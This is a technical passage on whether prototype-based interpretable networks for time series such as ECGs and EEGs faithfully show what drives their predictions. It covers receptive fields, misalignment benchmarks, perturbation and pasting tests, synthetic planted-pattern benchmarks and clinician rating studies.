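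## How much of the input a prototype match depends on

A display that highlights the matched interval can mislead the user if the match also depends on signal outside it, even if the display shows every change that the match tolerates inside the interval. This problem affects networks that compare latent features, because the receptive fields of those features can extend beyond the highlighted interval. It doesn't affect shapelets compared with the raw series, because the distance between a shapelet and a window uses only the values in that window.

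### Calculating the receptive field

For a convolutional encoder, the receptive field of a latent step follows from the settings of the layers. If layer *l* has kernel width kₗ, dilation dₗ and stride sₗ (the number of steps the kernel moves at a time), the field is

R = 1 + Σₗ dₗ(kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Without dilation, three layers with kernels of widths 8, 5 and 3 and a stride of 1 add 7, 4 and 2 steps to the initial single step, so R = 14. With dilations of 1, 2 and 4, they add 7, 8 and 8 steps, so R = 24, although the number of weights is the same.

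Each further latent step in a prototype extends the field by one input step. A prototype of *L* latent steps therefore depends on *L* + 13 input steps without dilation, and on *L* + 23 with it. The extra steps matter most for short prototypes. If *L* is 3, a figure that highlights three steps leaves out 13 of the 16 that can affect the match. If *L* is 180, it leaves out 13 of 193. (ProtoTSNet's prototypes have roughly these lengths on DuckDuckGeese and EigenWorms, though its kernels may have other widths.)

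Strides enlarge the field much faster. ProtoECGNet's encoder, a variant of the standard 18-layer convolutional network ResNet-18, reduces 1,000 time points to 32 latent steps. If its kernels have the standard widths along the time axis, the field of one latent step is 435 points, or 4.35 seconds. A local prototype covers three latent steps spaced 32 points apart, so its match can depend on 435 + 2 × 32 = 499 points, or about five seconds. The figure highlights 0.94 seconds of this.

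In the infarction example from the introduction, the highlight runs from second 5 to second 5.9, but under this assumption the match could depend on anything from about second 3 to second 8. The prototype may also depend on more than its own segment, which ends at second 9.8 of a ten-second training recording. Its receptive field extends almost two seconds past the end of the recording, where convolutional networks usually fill in zeros. The stored prototype may therefore partly encode that the recording is about to end, and a plot of the heartbeat would not show this.

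Some layers do not limit how much of the input a latent step can depend on. A recurrent layer, like the LSTM in TapNet, carries information along the series, so a latent step can depend on everything before it, and on everything after it if a second pass runs backwards. With full attention, every step can depend on every other step. Normalising a recording by its own mean and standard deviation also lets every point affect every feature. Song and colleagues avoid this in ProtoSSL by normalising each lead with its mean and standard deviation over the whole training set.

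### False matches and the effective field

Suppose each latent value is the sum of three neighbouring input points, and a prototype consists of one latent step with the value 3. The inputs (0, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0) both sum to 3, so they match the prototype exactly. If the figure shows only the central point, the user sees a 3 in one case and a 0 in the other. The inputs (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2) have the same central point, but their latent values are 3 and 7, so the second is a poor match.

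Here the picture doesn't show the information that decided the match. With a distance that tolerates differences in height or width, a careful user can at least see those differences between the two displayed stretches.

How often this matters depends on how much the outer parts of the receptive field influence the output. Stacking three kernels of width 3, with every weight equal to 1, gives a field of seven points that count 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 times in the output. The middle three points have 70 per cent of the total weight. The effective receptive field, the part with real influence, can therefore be much narrower than the theoretical one. Song and colleagues think this is probably true of existing prototype models, which work well in practice.

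However, a point with a small weight can still have a large effect if its value changes enough. In the example, a change of 7 at the edge moves the output as much as a change of 1 in the centre, so a burst of movement noise two seconds away could still alter the match. Training can also give the outer points large weights if that improves classification.

### Measuring misalignment in images

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a prototype match in an image classifier depends on pixels outside the highlighted region. It defines misalignment as the largest change in the prototype's similarity map that altering only those pixels can cause.

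Their benchmark approximates this maximum with an attack. For each test image, it takes the highest-scoring prototype and draws the box that a user would see, which is the smallest rectangle containing the top tenth of the similarity map. It then uses optimisation to alter the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, lowering the prototype's score as far as possible. The score couldn't fall if the match depended only on the pixels inside the box.

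The benchmark reports three quantities besides accuracy:

- The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap means their shared area divided by the total area they cover.
- The activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's score falls.
- The rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from wrong classes that score higher than the attacked one.

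Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and three of its successors on the bird photographs. TesNet measures similarity by projecting image features onto the prototypes, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. The table shows each model with its standard training and with the best variant of the training Sacha and colleagues propose to reduce misalignment.

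| Model and training | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, standard | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, aligned | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet, standard | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, aligned | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool, standard | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
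| ProtoPool, aligned | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree, standard | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, aligned | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

In the standard ProtoPNet, the attack lowered the top prototype's score by almost a quarter without changing the displayed part of the image, and about 13 prototypes from wrong classes then scored higher. Misalignment is therefore a practical problem, at least for this model.

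The activation changes are harder to compare between models because they depend on how each model computes its score. With the logarithmic formula that ProtoTSNet uses, doubling a squared distance from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score by 25 per cent, while doubling it from 2 to 4 lowers it by 45 per cent. TesNet's score isn't based on a distance. Sacha and colleagues suspect this is why it is so robust, since removing its special loss terms made little difference.

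Small, carefully chosen changes can fool most deep networks, so the attack may reveal general fragility rather than reliance on the background. The results show how much the outside of the box can affect the score, but not how much it does in ordinary photographs. They still give users a reason to doubt that the box contains all the evidence.

### Training the match to stay inside the box

To reduce misalignment, Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice. On the second pass, they blank out everything except the region where a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class responded most strongly. An alignment loss penalises the difference between the prototype's two similarity maps, *s* and *s̄*:

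L_align = ‖s − s̄‖

They also use masking augmentation, which covers random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. The alignment loss adds about 40 per cent to the training time, while the augmentation adds almost none.

For ProtoPNet on the bird dataset, the augmentation alone accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the activation change from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raising accuracy from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent. The alignment loss alone, at its highest weight, reduced the activation change to 2.9 per cent, but accuracy under attack was 66.5 per cent, slightly worse than with standard training. TesNet's best variant used only the augmentation.

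The result was the opposite on a dataset of car photographs. The augmentation alone left ProtoPNet's activation change at 28.3 per cent, against 28.4 with standard training, and adding the alignment loss at its highest weight reduced it to 1.3. The same weight lowered ProtoTree's accuracy on the birds from 82.5 to 72.4 per cent. The right combination evidently has to be found for each model and dataset, which requires the benchmark.

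### Misalignment of a time interval

The definition carries over to time series with one adjustment. Let the figure highlight the interval from *a* to *b*, and let s(x) be the prototype's similarity to the latent window that produced the highlighted match in series *x*. The misalignment is

M = max |s(x′) − s(x)|, over all allowed series x′ that equal x from a to b

The adjustment keeps the latent window fixed. Sacha and colleagues' definition compares entire similarity maps, so it also counts changes in how well the prototype matches the altered region, which are expected even in a perfectly aligned network. This may partly explain why the aligned TesNet still has a location change of 9 per cent when its score hardly moves, since the box depends on the whole map.

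The misalignment also depends on which changes to the hidden points are allowed. In the example where each latent value is a sum of three points, the match could become arbitrarily bad if the two hidden neighbours could take any value. If each neighbour may change by at most 1, the latent value for (0, 3, 0) stays between 1 and 5, so the squared distance to the prototype can rise from 0 to at most 4. If the figure displays all three points, the misalignment is zero.

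The benchmark's other quantities also have simple equivalents for time series. For example, if an attack moves the highlight from seconds 5–5.9 to seconds 5.45–6.35, the two intervals share 0.45 of the 1.35 seconds they cover together. The location change is the fraction they don't share, which is 67 per cent.

There seems to be no published measurement of misalignment in a prototype network for time series. The image results can't fill this gap because the architectures and data differ. There is some reason to expect misalignment in ECGs. Neighbouring beats often share the same abnormality, so a match can depend on several beats rather than only the one displayed without reducing accuracy, and the classification loss doesn't penalise this. A five-second receptive field covers about six beats at a normal heart rate, so a prototype that supposedly represents the shape of one beat could also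 respond to the spacing between beats.

### The dispute over inherent faithfulness

Some researchers call projection-based explanations inherently faithful because the similarity score is part of the model's computation. Critics answer that a visualization of the score can be misleading even when the score itself is faithful.

Supporters and critics of the claim that prototype explanations are faithful partly agree. In the main text of their ProtoSSL paper, Song and colleagues claim inherent faithfulness, but in the supplement they criticise ProtoPNet and ProtoECGNet for highlighting regions without accounting for the true receptive field. They write that this may confound the interpretation of the prototypes and limit how deep the encoder can be. Sacha and colleagues credit ProtoPNet with highly faithful explanations, then show that its boxes can mislead. They also cite a 2021 study by Hoffmann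 and colleagues, who found a gap between similarity in latent space and similarity in the input.

Both groups in effect accept that the picture is faithful about location if nothing outside the displayed interval can change the match, or if anything that can has a negligible effect. An architecture can guarantee the first condition, but the second has to be measured for each trained model. Calling a prototype network "inherently" faithful is an overstatement unless at least one of these conditions has been shown to hold.

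Even perfect alignment would show only where the evidence is, not which properties of the signal produced the match or how much that prototype contributed to the prediction.

### Wider displays and shorter fields

The simplest remedy is to highlight the whole receptive field. Małkus and colleagues say that ProtoTSNet takes the receptive field into account when it maps prototypes back to input segments. Highlighting the whole field does not reduce accuracy, but it makes the explanation less specific. With the five-second field calculated above, it would highlight half of a ten-second ECG for every local match. Shading each point by its influence would be more informative than one wide box, since most of the field may matter little.

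Another remedy is to shorten the receptive field. *CoLaX* (2026) learns local prototypes that serve as convolution filters on the raw input, so each prototype responds only to a stretch of its own length. However, it applies a softmax across all the prototypes to the match strengths at each time step. As in the DTW network, a prototype that matches poorly can therefore still get a high value if the others match even worse.

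Shorter receptive fields also give the encoder less context. Sacha and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with VGG16, an older image network with a narrower receptive field, instead of the ResNet. The activation change under attack fell from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 76.4 to 71.0 per cent. The two networks differ in other ways, so the narrower field may not explain all of either change.

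Alignment training keeps the long receptive field but trains the network not to use most of it. For time series, the mask would need to be chosen with care. Setting everything outside an interval to zero creates a jump at any edge where the signal isn't near zero, and a kernel such as (−1, 0, 1) responds strongly to jumps. The network could then learn to handle artificial edges that don't occur in real recordings. A gradual mask may not work either. When Sacha and colleagues used a mask whose values followed the similarity map instead of a sharp cut-off, it generally failed to align the prototypes and made ProtoTree considerably less accurate.

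### One prototype for a whole window

If the network receives only the stretch that the user sees, nothing outside it can affect the match. *ProtoEEGNet* (Tang, Willard and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to find epileptiform discharges in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. These discharges are brief abnormal spikes that occur between seizures. Each of the 16,646 samples lasts one second and has 128 time points and 37 channels. Eight specialists voted on whether each sample contained a discharge, and the number of yes votes, from 0 to 8, served as the class label.

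ProtoEEGNet is based on SpikeNet, an existing black-box network for this task. Tang and colleagues widened the kernel of the last convolution from 8 to 10 so that the encoder outputs a single latent step of 128 features. Each of the 108 prototypes thus represents a complete one-second EEG. They chose complete recordings because specialists read the channels in relation to one another and would find a fragment hard to judge.

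ProtoEEGNet reached an AUROC of 0.861 on all test samples, compared with 0.855 for SpikeNet. Without the ambiguous samples, those with three to five votes, the values were 0.928 and 0.914. The small lead may come from additional training data, since Tang and colleagues' data include more than SpikeNet's dataset. Either way, the whole-window prototypes didn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

This makes the explanation less specific. The user learns that two one-second EEG samples, each with 4,736 measurements, are similar, but not which wave or channel makes them similar. Because a discharge is brief, this may be acceptable for one-second samples. For a ten-second ECG, the same approach would be equivalent to using whole-series prototypes.

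ProtoSSL applies the same idea to longer recordings by encoding each one-second window separately. Song and colleagues say that the highlighted region is then exactly what the model uses to make its prediction. This is true of the location highlighted for each prototype, because the prototype's similarity to a window depends only on that window. But the full prediction also uses other prototypes, whose best matches can lie in other windows.

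Cutting the signal into windows first can also split a pattern. The windows start every half-second, so a pattern of up to half a second always fits completely into at least one window, but a longer one may not. A normal heartbeat often takes slightly more than half a second from the start of its first small wave to the end of its last, so some beats don't fit completely into any window.

No experiment isolates how much accuracy a model loses by limiting each prototype match to a window of the input. On PTB-XL, the version of the window-based model that learns its prototypes from labels reached an AUROC of 0.900. ProtoECGNet's single branch of local prototypes, which has a much longer receptive field, reached 0.909. The two also differ in their final classifiers and in the number of prototypes per label, so the difference of 0.009 is only a rough indication of the loss.

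### Soft and hard selection of segments

A model can select the parts of the series that the classifier may use, instead of limiting what the encoder sees around each match. SoftShape (Liu et al., 2025) makes a soft selection, using weights that rank the segments by importance. As Lee and colleagues point out, it still processes the less important segments.

A segment with a low weight can still have a large effect if its feature value is large. For example, a segment with a weight of 0.05 and a feature value of 40 contributes 2 to a weighted sum, while one with a weight of 0.95 and a value of 1 contributes 0.95. SoftShape's mean accuracy fell from 84.0 to 78.2 per cent when Lee and colleagues restricted it to its top segments, which suggests that the remaining segments are important to the full model. A figure that shows only the top segments would leave out their contribution.

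INSHAPE keeps each segment unchanged or sets it to zero. Its selector network processes each segment separately and outputs the probability of keeping it. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the number of kept points.

INSHAPE averaged 84 per cent accuracy on the 128 UCR datasets and ranked first on 46 of them, but this performance requires extra computation and depends partly on the design of each component. Classifying 30 seconds of EEG took about half a second. On the 18 datasets used for the ablations, INSHAPE averaged 86.8 per cent with its default settings. Replacing the change-point algorithm with fixed-length segments lowered this to 79.9 or 76.7 per cent, depending on the length. Replacing the classifier with either of two other recent networks lowered it to 82.1 or 78.6 per cent.

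The algorithm's own penalty determines how readily it divides a series:

| Penalty on change points | Accuracy (%) | Share of the series kept (%) | Segments kept per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83.7 | 53.5 | 2.34 |
| 0.1 (default) | 86.8 | 48.3 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 82.3 | 55.9 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 69.8 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 0.94 |

At the highest penalty, the model keeps about four-fifths of the series, usually as a single segment, which explains very little.

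### Whether the selection itself carries the label

Lee and colleagues say that INSHAPE's classification depends only on the selected segments. This is true of the values that the classifier receives, but the classifier can also use the pattern of zeros that replace the unselected segments. Suppose every series has one peak, tall in class A and short in class B, and the selector keeps only the short peaks. Every series in class A would then reach the classifier as a row of zeros, and the classifier could label all of them correctly. The tall peak would have determined the class, but the explanation would be blank. If the selector also kept a dip that occurs in both classes, the explanation would present the dip as the reason for class A.

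The training objective doesn't prevent this, and dropping the tall peaks even lowers the penalty on kept points. Having the selector process each segment separately doesn't prevent it either, since in the example the selector needs only the peak as input. The segment boundaries can also carry information, because the change-point algorithm uses the whole series to place them.

The last row of the table gives an average of 0.94 segments per series, so at least 6 per cent of the series, averaged over the datasets, had no segment selected. The classifier gives every empty input from the same dataset the same label, whatever the series looked like. Some of these cases may be failures of the selector, so they don't prove that it learned a code. With the default settings, the average is too high to tell whether any selections are empty.

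Other results fit either reading. When Lee and colleagues replaced each selected segment with the nearest shared pattern, accuracy was still 81.5 per cent, but the replacements kept each segment's rough shape and position, so either could explain the accuracy. In ECG5000, the selected segments lie in or near the main spike of the heartbeat, where a cardiologist would look for an abnormal beat. The selection is therefore plausible, but a selector could also signal the class through its choice of segments around the spike.

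In some tasks, such as telling apart Lee and colleagues' two orders of peaks, the evidence is where the peaks are, and users can see this in the figure. But the figure can mislead them if the classifier relies on parts of the input that the selector left out, because users will normally assume that an unhighlighted stretch is irrelevant.

A direct test would be to replace all the kept values with ones and train a new classifier on the resulting mask of ones and zeros. If it did no better than always guessing the largest class, the choice and position of the segments alone would carry little usable information about the label. If it came close to 84 per cent on the UCR datasets, the displayed curves would add little information beyond the mask. Lee and colleagues vary the segmentation, its penalty and the classifier in their ablations, but they don't separate the effect of the mask from that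 of the values.

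## Testing whether the displayed pattern drives the prediction

Training a classifier on INSHAPE's masks would test one particular design. A perturbation test, which is simpler and works for any trained model, involves altering part of the input, running the same network again and comparing the outputs. For a prototype network, the test should record both the prototype's similarity score and the probability of the predicted class. If altering the highlighted stretch halves the probability but leaves the similarity score unchanged, the network used the stretch for something other than the displayed match.

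When the final layer is linear, the effect of a similarity score on the prediction can be calculated exactly without altering the input. In the two-class example for ProtoTSNet, prototype A had a similarity of 2.40 and class A had a probability of 0.95. Setting that similarity to zero changes the class scores to −0.21 and 0.41 and lowers the probability of class A to 0.35. The tests have to alter the signal because the uncertainty is in how the signal produces the similarity score.

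### Removing the segment, or everything else

The most direct test is to replace the highlighted segment with a filler and measure how far the predicted class's probability falls. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on something in the segment. Replacing other segments of the same length serves as a control, because some networks' predictions change whenever any segment is replaced. For example, if replacing the highlighted second of an ECG lowers the probability by 0.30 and replacing a random second lowers it by 0.25 on average, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence that the highlighted second in particular matters.

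A small fall in the predicted probability is harder to interpret. An abnormality often appears in every beat of a recording, so when one beat is removed, the network can match another. ProtoECGNet averages its five best matches, which probably makes it even less sensitive to the removal of one. The probability could therefore stay the same even if the network had relied on the removed segment. Removing every beat with a similar score would show whether it had, but might leave very little of the recording.

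Removing a pattern also doesn't work as a test when the prediction depends on the pattern's absence. The GunPoint tree predicts a gun when no dip occurs, so there is nothing to remove. One would have to add the dip and see whether the prediction changes.

The complementary test keeps the highlighted segment and replaces everything else with filler. If the probability stays high, the segment seems to be enough on its own. But keeping 0.9 seconds of a ten-second ECG means replacing 91 per cent of the input, so a fall in probability may only mean that the altered input is unlike the training data. A high probability can also be misleading, because a network may assign one class a high probability even when the input contains no information. If filler alone gets a probability of 0.80 and including the segment raises it to 0.85, the segment has added little.

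### What to put in the gap

Zeros are the easiest filler, but they can create artificial edges, as they can in alignment training. Take the kernel (−1, 0, 1) and the series (10, 10, 12, 14, 12, 10, 10), which has a bump on a baseline of 10. The kernel's outputs are 2, 4, 0, −4 and −2. If zeros replace the three values of the bump, the outputs become −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, so the kernel responds more strongly without the bump than with it. If the training data have no such edges, the network's reaction is weak evidence of how much it needed the bump. Random noise causes a similar problem in smooth signals because it jumps at every step.

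In a z-normalised series, the mean is zero, so filling the gap with zeros is the same as filling it with the mean. This still leaves a jump at any edge of the gap where the signal is far from its mean. If the program then normalises the series again, the values outside the gap also change.

*ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains an existing classifier by replacing segments with straight lines instead and recording the effect on its output. In the example, a line between the neighbouring 10s reduces all five outputs to zero. The paper tests the method on ECGs with annotated regions and measures the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every annotated point ranks above every other point. ShapeX reached 0.723 with straight lines and 0.709 with zeros, so the choice of filler made only a small difference there.

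A straight line can itself be meaningful, though. In the recordings of preterm infants, replacing a heartbeat with a line creates a long pause, which is a sign of severe bradycardia, so the replacement could raise the probability of that class.

It is usually better to fill the segment with a real stretch from another recording that lacks the pattern, adjusted to meet the signal at both ends. To test the shape of a heartbeat, for example, one would replace it with an ordinary beat whose spike falls at the same moment, which keeps the rhythm intact. The replacement may itself contain evidence for some class, so it is safer to average over many replacements. If two reasonable fillers give very different results, neither result alone is good evidence about the segment.

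One can also remove the segments from the training data and train a new model, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs. Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, list this among the ways to validate explanations in cardiology. However, it tests whether a new model can classify without the segments, not whether the original model relied on them. Suppose either of two peaks identifies the class and the original network relied entirely on the first. After retraining without the first peak, the new network would use the second, and accuracy wouldn't fall.

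### Necessary and sufficient segments

The removal and keep-only tests can give opposite answers for the same segment. The probabilities in this table are invented. They show how likely a network considers an infarction in two recordings:

| Input (all numbers invented) | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| matched segment replaced with filler | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| only the matched segment kept | 0.28 | 0.83 |
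| filler only | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In recording A, removing the segment lowers the probability of infarction by 0.57, enough to change the prediction. But the segment alone gives a probability of only 0.28, barely more than pure filler. The segment is necessary for the prediction but not sufficient, so the network must combine it with something elsewhere in the recording. A figure that shows only this segment omits evidence the network needed to predict an infarction.

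In recording B, the abnormality appears in several beats. Any one of them is sufficient for the prediction, but none is necessary because the others can replace it. A user can conclude that the displayed beat supports the diagnosis, but not that the prediction would have been different without it. Researchers who ran only the removal test would wrongly conclude that the displayed beat is irrelevant.

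Both terms apply only to a particular recording, model and filler. They are also matters of degree, since the cut-off of 0.5 is a convention and a fall from 0.92 to 0.55 would matter too.

Some methods combine the two tests into one number. ShapeX computes the Shapley value of each segment, which is the average change in the output when the segment joins a set of other segments. With only two parts, the matched segment and the rest, this is the average of what the segment adds to pure filler and what it adds to the rest. The value is (0.08 + 0.57)/2 = 0.325 for recording A and (0.63 + 0.02)/2 = 0.325 for recording B. The Shapley value divides the total change in output fairly between the parts, but a user can't tell from it whether the segment was necessary or sufficient.

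Huang and colleagues argue that their Shapley values measure a causal effect on the model's prediction, whereas other methods only find correlations. This is reasonable to the extent that their program intervenes on the input. However, it measures the effect of replacing a segment with a straight line, and to save time it averages only over sets of segments connected to that segment.

### Altering, moving and pasting the segment

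Altering the series around the displayed segment while keeping the segment intact tests whether the match depends only on that segment. If it does, the prototype's score for the segment should stay the same. The misalignment metrics of Sacha and colleagues measure how much the match depends on the surroundings. The class probability may change even in a perfectly aligned network, because other prototypes match other parts of the series.

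None of these tests shows which property of the segment mattered, because that requires changing each property separately. Suppose a network explains a prediction of bundle branch block with a prototype whose main spike is 0.14 seconds wide. Narrowing the spike in the test recording to 0.09 seconds, without changing its height, should lower the similarity score considerably. If the score hardly changes, the width didn't produce the match, even if it stands out in the figure. The same procedure works for height and position.

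These changes can have side effects. Moving one beat also changes the intervals before and after it, so a lower probability may be due to the changed rhythm. Doubling the height of one spike makes it differ from its neighbours in a way that may never occur in a real heart, healthy or sick. It is best to keep changes within the range of real recordings and to scale all the beats together when changing height.

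In a pasting test, the experimenter copies the highlighted segment into a series of another class and checks whether the prediction changes to the pattern's class. This works well with prototypes taken from training series, since both the segment and the series it is pasted into are real. Pasting can also test whether the network relies on a pattern's absence, for example by adding the dip seen in empty-handed recordings to a recording with a gun. The seams between the two signals can affect the prediction, and so can differences between the two people recorded. Pasting a second segment from the same source series, one that the network didn't highlight, is a good control for both.

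Mozolewski and colleagues did something similar with 12-lead ECGs, but to show users how a recording would have to change to get another diagnosis. Their classifier is an ordinary deep network without built-in prototypes, so they estimated which parts of each ECG were important to the classifier, clustered the recordings by these parts using DTW and took a central member of each cluster as a prototype. They then lined up a prototype's main spikes with those of the query and copied the prototype's important parts into the query.

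The diagnosis changed as intended in 81.3 per cent of cases. The rate was 98.9 per cent for infarction but only 13.2 per cent for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. One possible reason is that the method also scales the prototype to fit the query, so the tall spikes typical of hypertrophy may be lost.

The altered ECGs differ from the originals in 78 per cent of the signal. A new diagnosis is unsurprising when so much of the signal has been replaced, and it is weak evidence about the effect of any one segment. The same experiment would be much more informative for a prototype that covers less than a second.

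### Retraining with new seeds

A number called the seed determines the network's random initial weights and the random order of the training data. Training with another seed may give an equally accurate network with different prototypes. To measure the difference, one can compare the training segments that the prototypes come from, or the intervals that the two networks highlight in the same test series. The overlap measure from the misalignment benchmark can be used for the intervals. The prototype vectors can't be compared directly, because each run has its own latent space.

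There is little published evidence on whether retraining a model produces the same prototypes. Małkus and colleagues trained ProtoTSNet five times on the Libras hand movements for each setting. In every run, some classes had two near-identical prototypes and others had two distinct ones. They consider this informative for experts, but they don't measure whether the same movement becomes a prototype in each run, and the prototypes they plot come from a single run. Song and colleagues average their accuracy results over five seeds, which shows that ProtoSSL's performance is repeatable but not that its explanations are.

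Unstable prototypes, which differ from one trained network to another, can still be faithful. If a class has two reliable signs, one network may use the first and another the second, and both explanations can be correct. Each prototype then describes one trained network, not the only pattern that identifies the class. Stable prototypes can also be unfaithful, for example if every network highlights the main spike of a heartbeat but its matches depend on the spacing between beats.

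### Planted patterns

With real data, nobody knows for certain where the class information is. Synthetic data solve this problem because the experimenter plants a pattern at a known place and makes everything else independent of the class.

To test ProtoTSNet, Małkus and colleagues generated series with three channels and 100 time steps. Two of the channels contain saw-tooth and rectangular patterns in the first 40 steps, and their combination determines which of four classes a series belongs to. The remaining 60 steps are random. With 1,000 training series and one prototype of 20 steps per class, the network classified all 100 test series correctly.

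The perfect accuracy implies that the network found the class information in the first 40 steps, since the rest of the series contains none. The plotted prototypes show how closely it located the planted patterns. All four overlap them, but the one for class 3 also covers a substantial stretch of irrelevant signal. Małkus and colleagues explain that a small part of the pattern is enough to tell the classes apart, so training does not move the prototype further. They expect this to happen less with real data, because irrelevant parts vary between series and prototypes are rarely perfect. But the last 60 steps vary between these series too, so it's not clear why real data would be much better.

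A user who sees the class 3 prototype can't tell which part of it matters. An easy follow-up would be to replace the irrelevant part of the test series with different random noise. If the similarity score stays the same, the network ignores that part and the figure should leave it out. If the score changes, noise is affecting the match.

Huang and colleagues created four larger benchmarks, each with 10,000 training and 2,000 test series of 800 steps. In two of them, the class depends on how many copies of a short pattern the series contains, and in the other two, on which pattern it contains. They had noticed that the patterns planted in earlier benchmarks were much taller than their surroundings, so a method that only flags unusual values would do well. To address this, they made the pattern no taller than the background in one dataset of each pair.

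They compared ShapeX with methods that score individual time points. Integrated Gradients adds up the classifier's gradients between a baseline and the input, Dynamask learns which points it can mask, and TimeX++ trains a further network to produce the scores. For a convolutional classifier, the AUPRC values were:

| What determines the class | Height of the pattern | ShapeX | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | TimeX++ |
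|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of copies | same as background | 0.620 | 0.339 | 0.349 | 0.318 |
| number of copies | taller | 0.810 | 0.410 | 0.402 | 0.196 |
| type of pattern | same as background | 0.695 | 0.343 | 0.287 | 0.116 |
| type of pattern | taller | 0.679 | 0.353 | 0.330 | 0.117 |

ShapeX was clearly better than the other three methods at finding the planted patterns. The ranking of those three depends on the classifier. When a transformer replaced the convolutional network, TimeX++ scored 0.639 on the second dataset.

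But ShapeX could find the planted pattern even if the classifier relied on something else, because it learns its shapelets from the true class labels, separately from the classifier it explains. An ablation by Huang and colleagues suggests that this is a real concern. On the annotated ECGs, they tested a variant that uses the match strength of ShapeX's shapelets directly as the importance score and, by their description, doesn't use the classifier at all. It still reached an AUPRC of 0.698, compared with 0.723 for the full method and 0.660 for TimeX++, the best competitor, though it recovered less of the annotated regions than the full method.

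ShapeX's results on these ECGs are also nearly the same for three different classifiers: 0.723 for a transformer, 0.720 for a convolutional network and 0.721 for an LSTM. Huang and colleagues see this as robustness. All three classifiers may rely on the same regions, but the results would also be similar if the explanation mostly reflected the data and not the classifier. Repeating the experiment on a classifier with random weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

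A planted-pattern benchmark is therefore convincing only if the experimenter checks that the classifier depends on the pattern, for example by replacing it and confirming that accuracy falls to chance. The ECG annotations raise a similar problem because they mark the main spikes, while the task is to detect atrial fibrillation, which doctors recognise largely by the irregular spacing of the spikes and the absence of small waves between them. If a classifier used those small waves, a faithful explanation would look wrong because it would highlight a region the annotations don't mark.

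On the UCR archive, which has no annotations, Huang and colleagues replaced time points in order of importance score, starting with the lowest, and measured how well the classifier still performed. Averaged over 112 datasets, performance held up best with ShapeX at every level of replacement. This test does run the classifier, and it measures whether the top-ranked points are sufficient. It doesn't distinguish well between methods on datasets where the evidence is spread over the whole series, because almost any selection of points preserves enough of it. The shuffling experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that such datasets are common in the archive.

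### Studies with people

Mozolewski and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. In 43 per cent of them, the researchers didn't validate their explanations, and only 11 per cent involved clinical experts. The few human studies of prototype networks for time series are therefore welcome, but they measure different things that are easily confused.

The review of ProtoECGNet measured how much two physicians approved of its prototypes. Their average scores for representativeness differed by 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Sethi and colleagues excluded recordings that the physicians identified as mislabelled. This is reasonable for judging how clear the remaining prototypes are, but the network still uses the excluded ones, so the averages may overstate the quality of its prototypes.

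The review also had no ratings of random segments for comparison. Projection attaches each prototype to a recording with the right diagnosis, so even a random segment from such a recording might get a decent rating. This makes it hard to say how much the training contributed to the ratings. Sethi and colleagues say they didn't test whether the explanations improve trust or diagnostic accuracy. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* also measured approval when cardiologists checked ProSeNet's heartbeats.

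Song and colleagues compared the frozen version of ProtoSSL with a model that had learned its prototypes directly from the labels. Seven final-year medical students judged the two models' explanations for 20 ECGs from PTB-XL without knowing which model had produced them. The ECGs covered anterior infarction, left and right bundle branch block, and premature ventricular beats.

| Question | ProtoSSL, frozen | Prototypes learned from labels | Difference (95% interval) |
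|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prototype a good example of the diagnosis? | 91.4% yes | 66.4% yes | 25.0 points (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Do the prototype and the test ECG match convincingly? | 82.9% yes | 67.9% yes | 15.0 points (5.0 to 25.0) |

The p-value was 0.0156 for both questions, the smallest value the test can produce with seven participants (2/2⁷). This means that all seven rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions, though they all came from one institution.

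This again measures approval, but it is also the best evidence in this field that approval and performance can diverge, because the model with the less popular prototypes predicts better on PTB-XL. Song and colleagues suspect that training on labels selects patterns that help classification but are less typical of the diagnosis. If so, an unpopular prototype may accurately show what the model uses, and replacing it with a more popular one would make the explanation worse.

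The second question is closer to the model's behaviour because it tests whether people see the similarity that the network computed. But a student who accepted any two recordings with the same diagnosis as a match would also answer yes most of the time. A test of whether people and the network agree about similarity would also need to include pairs with the same diagnosis that the network scored as dissimilar.

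Song and colleagues included only ECGs that both models had classified correctly, so that wrong diagnoses wouldn't influence the ratings. They note that this may make the explanations look better than they would in practice. A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction could do harm, so it is important to know whether users would notice the error.

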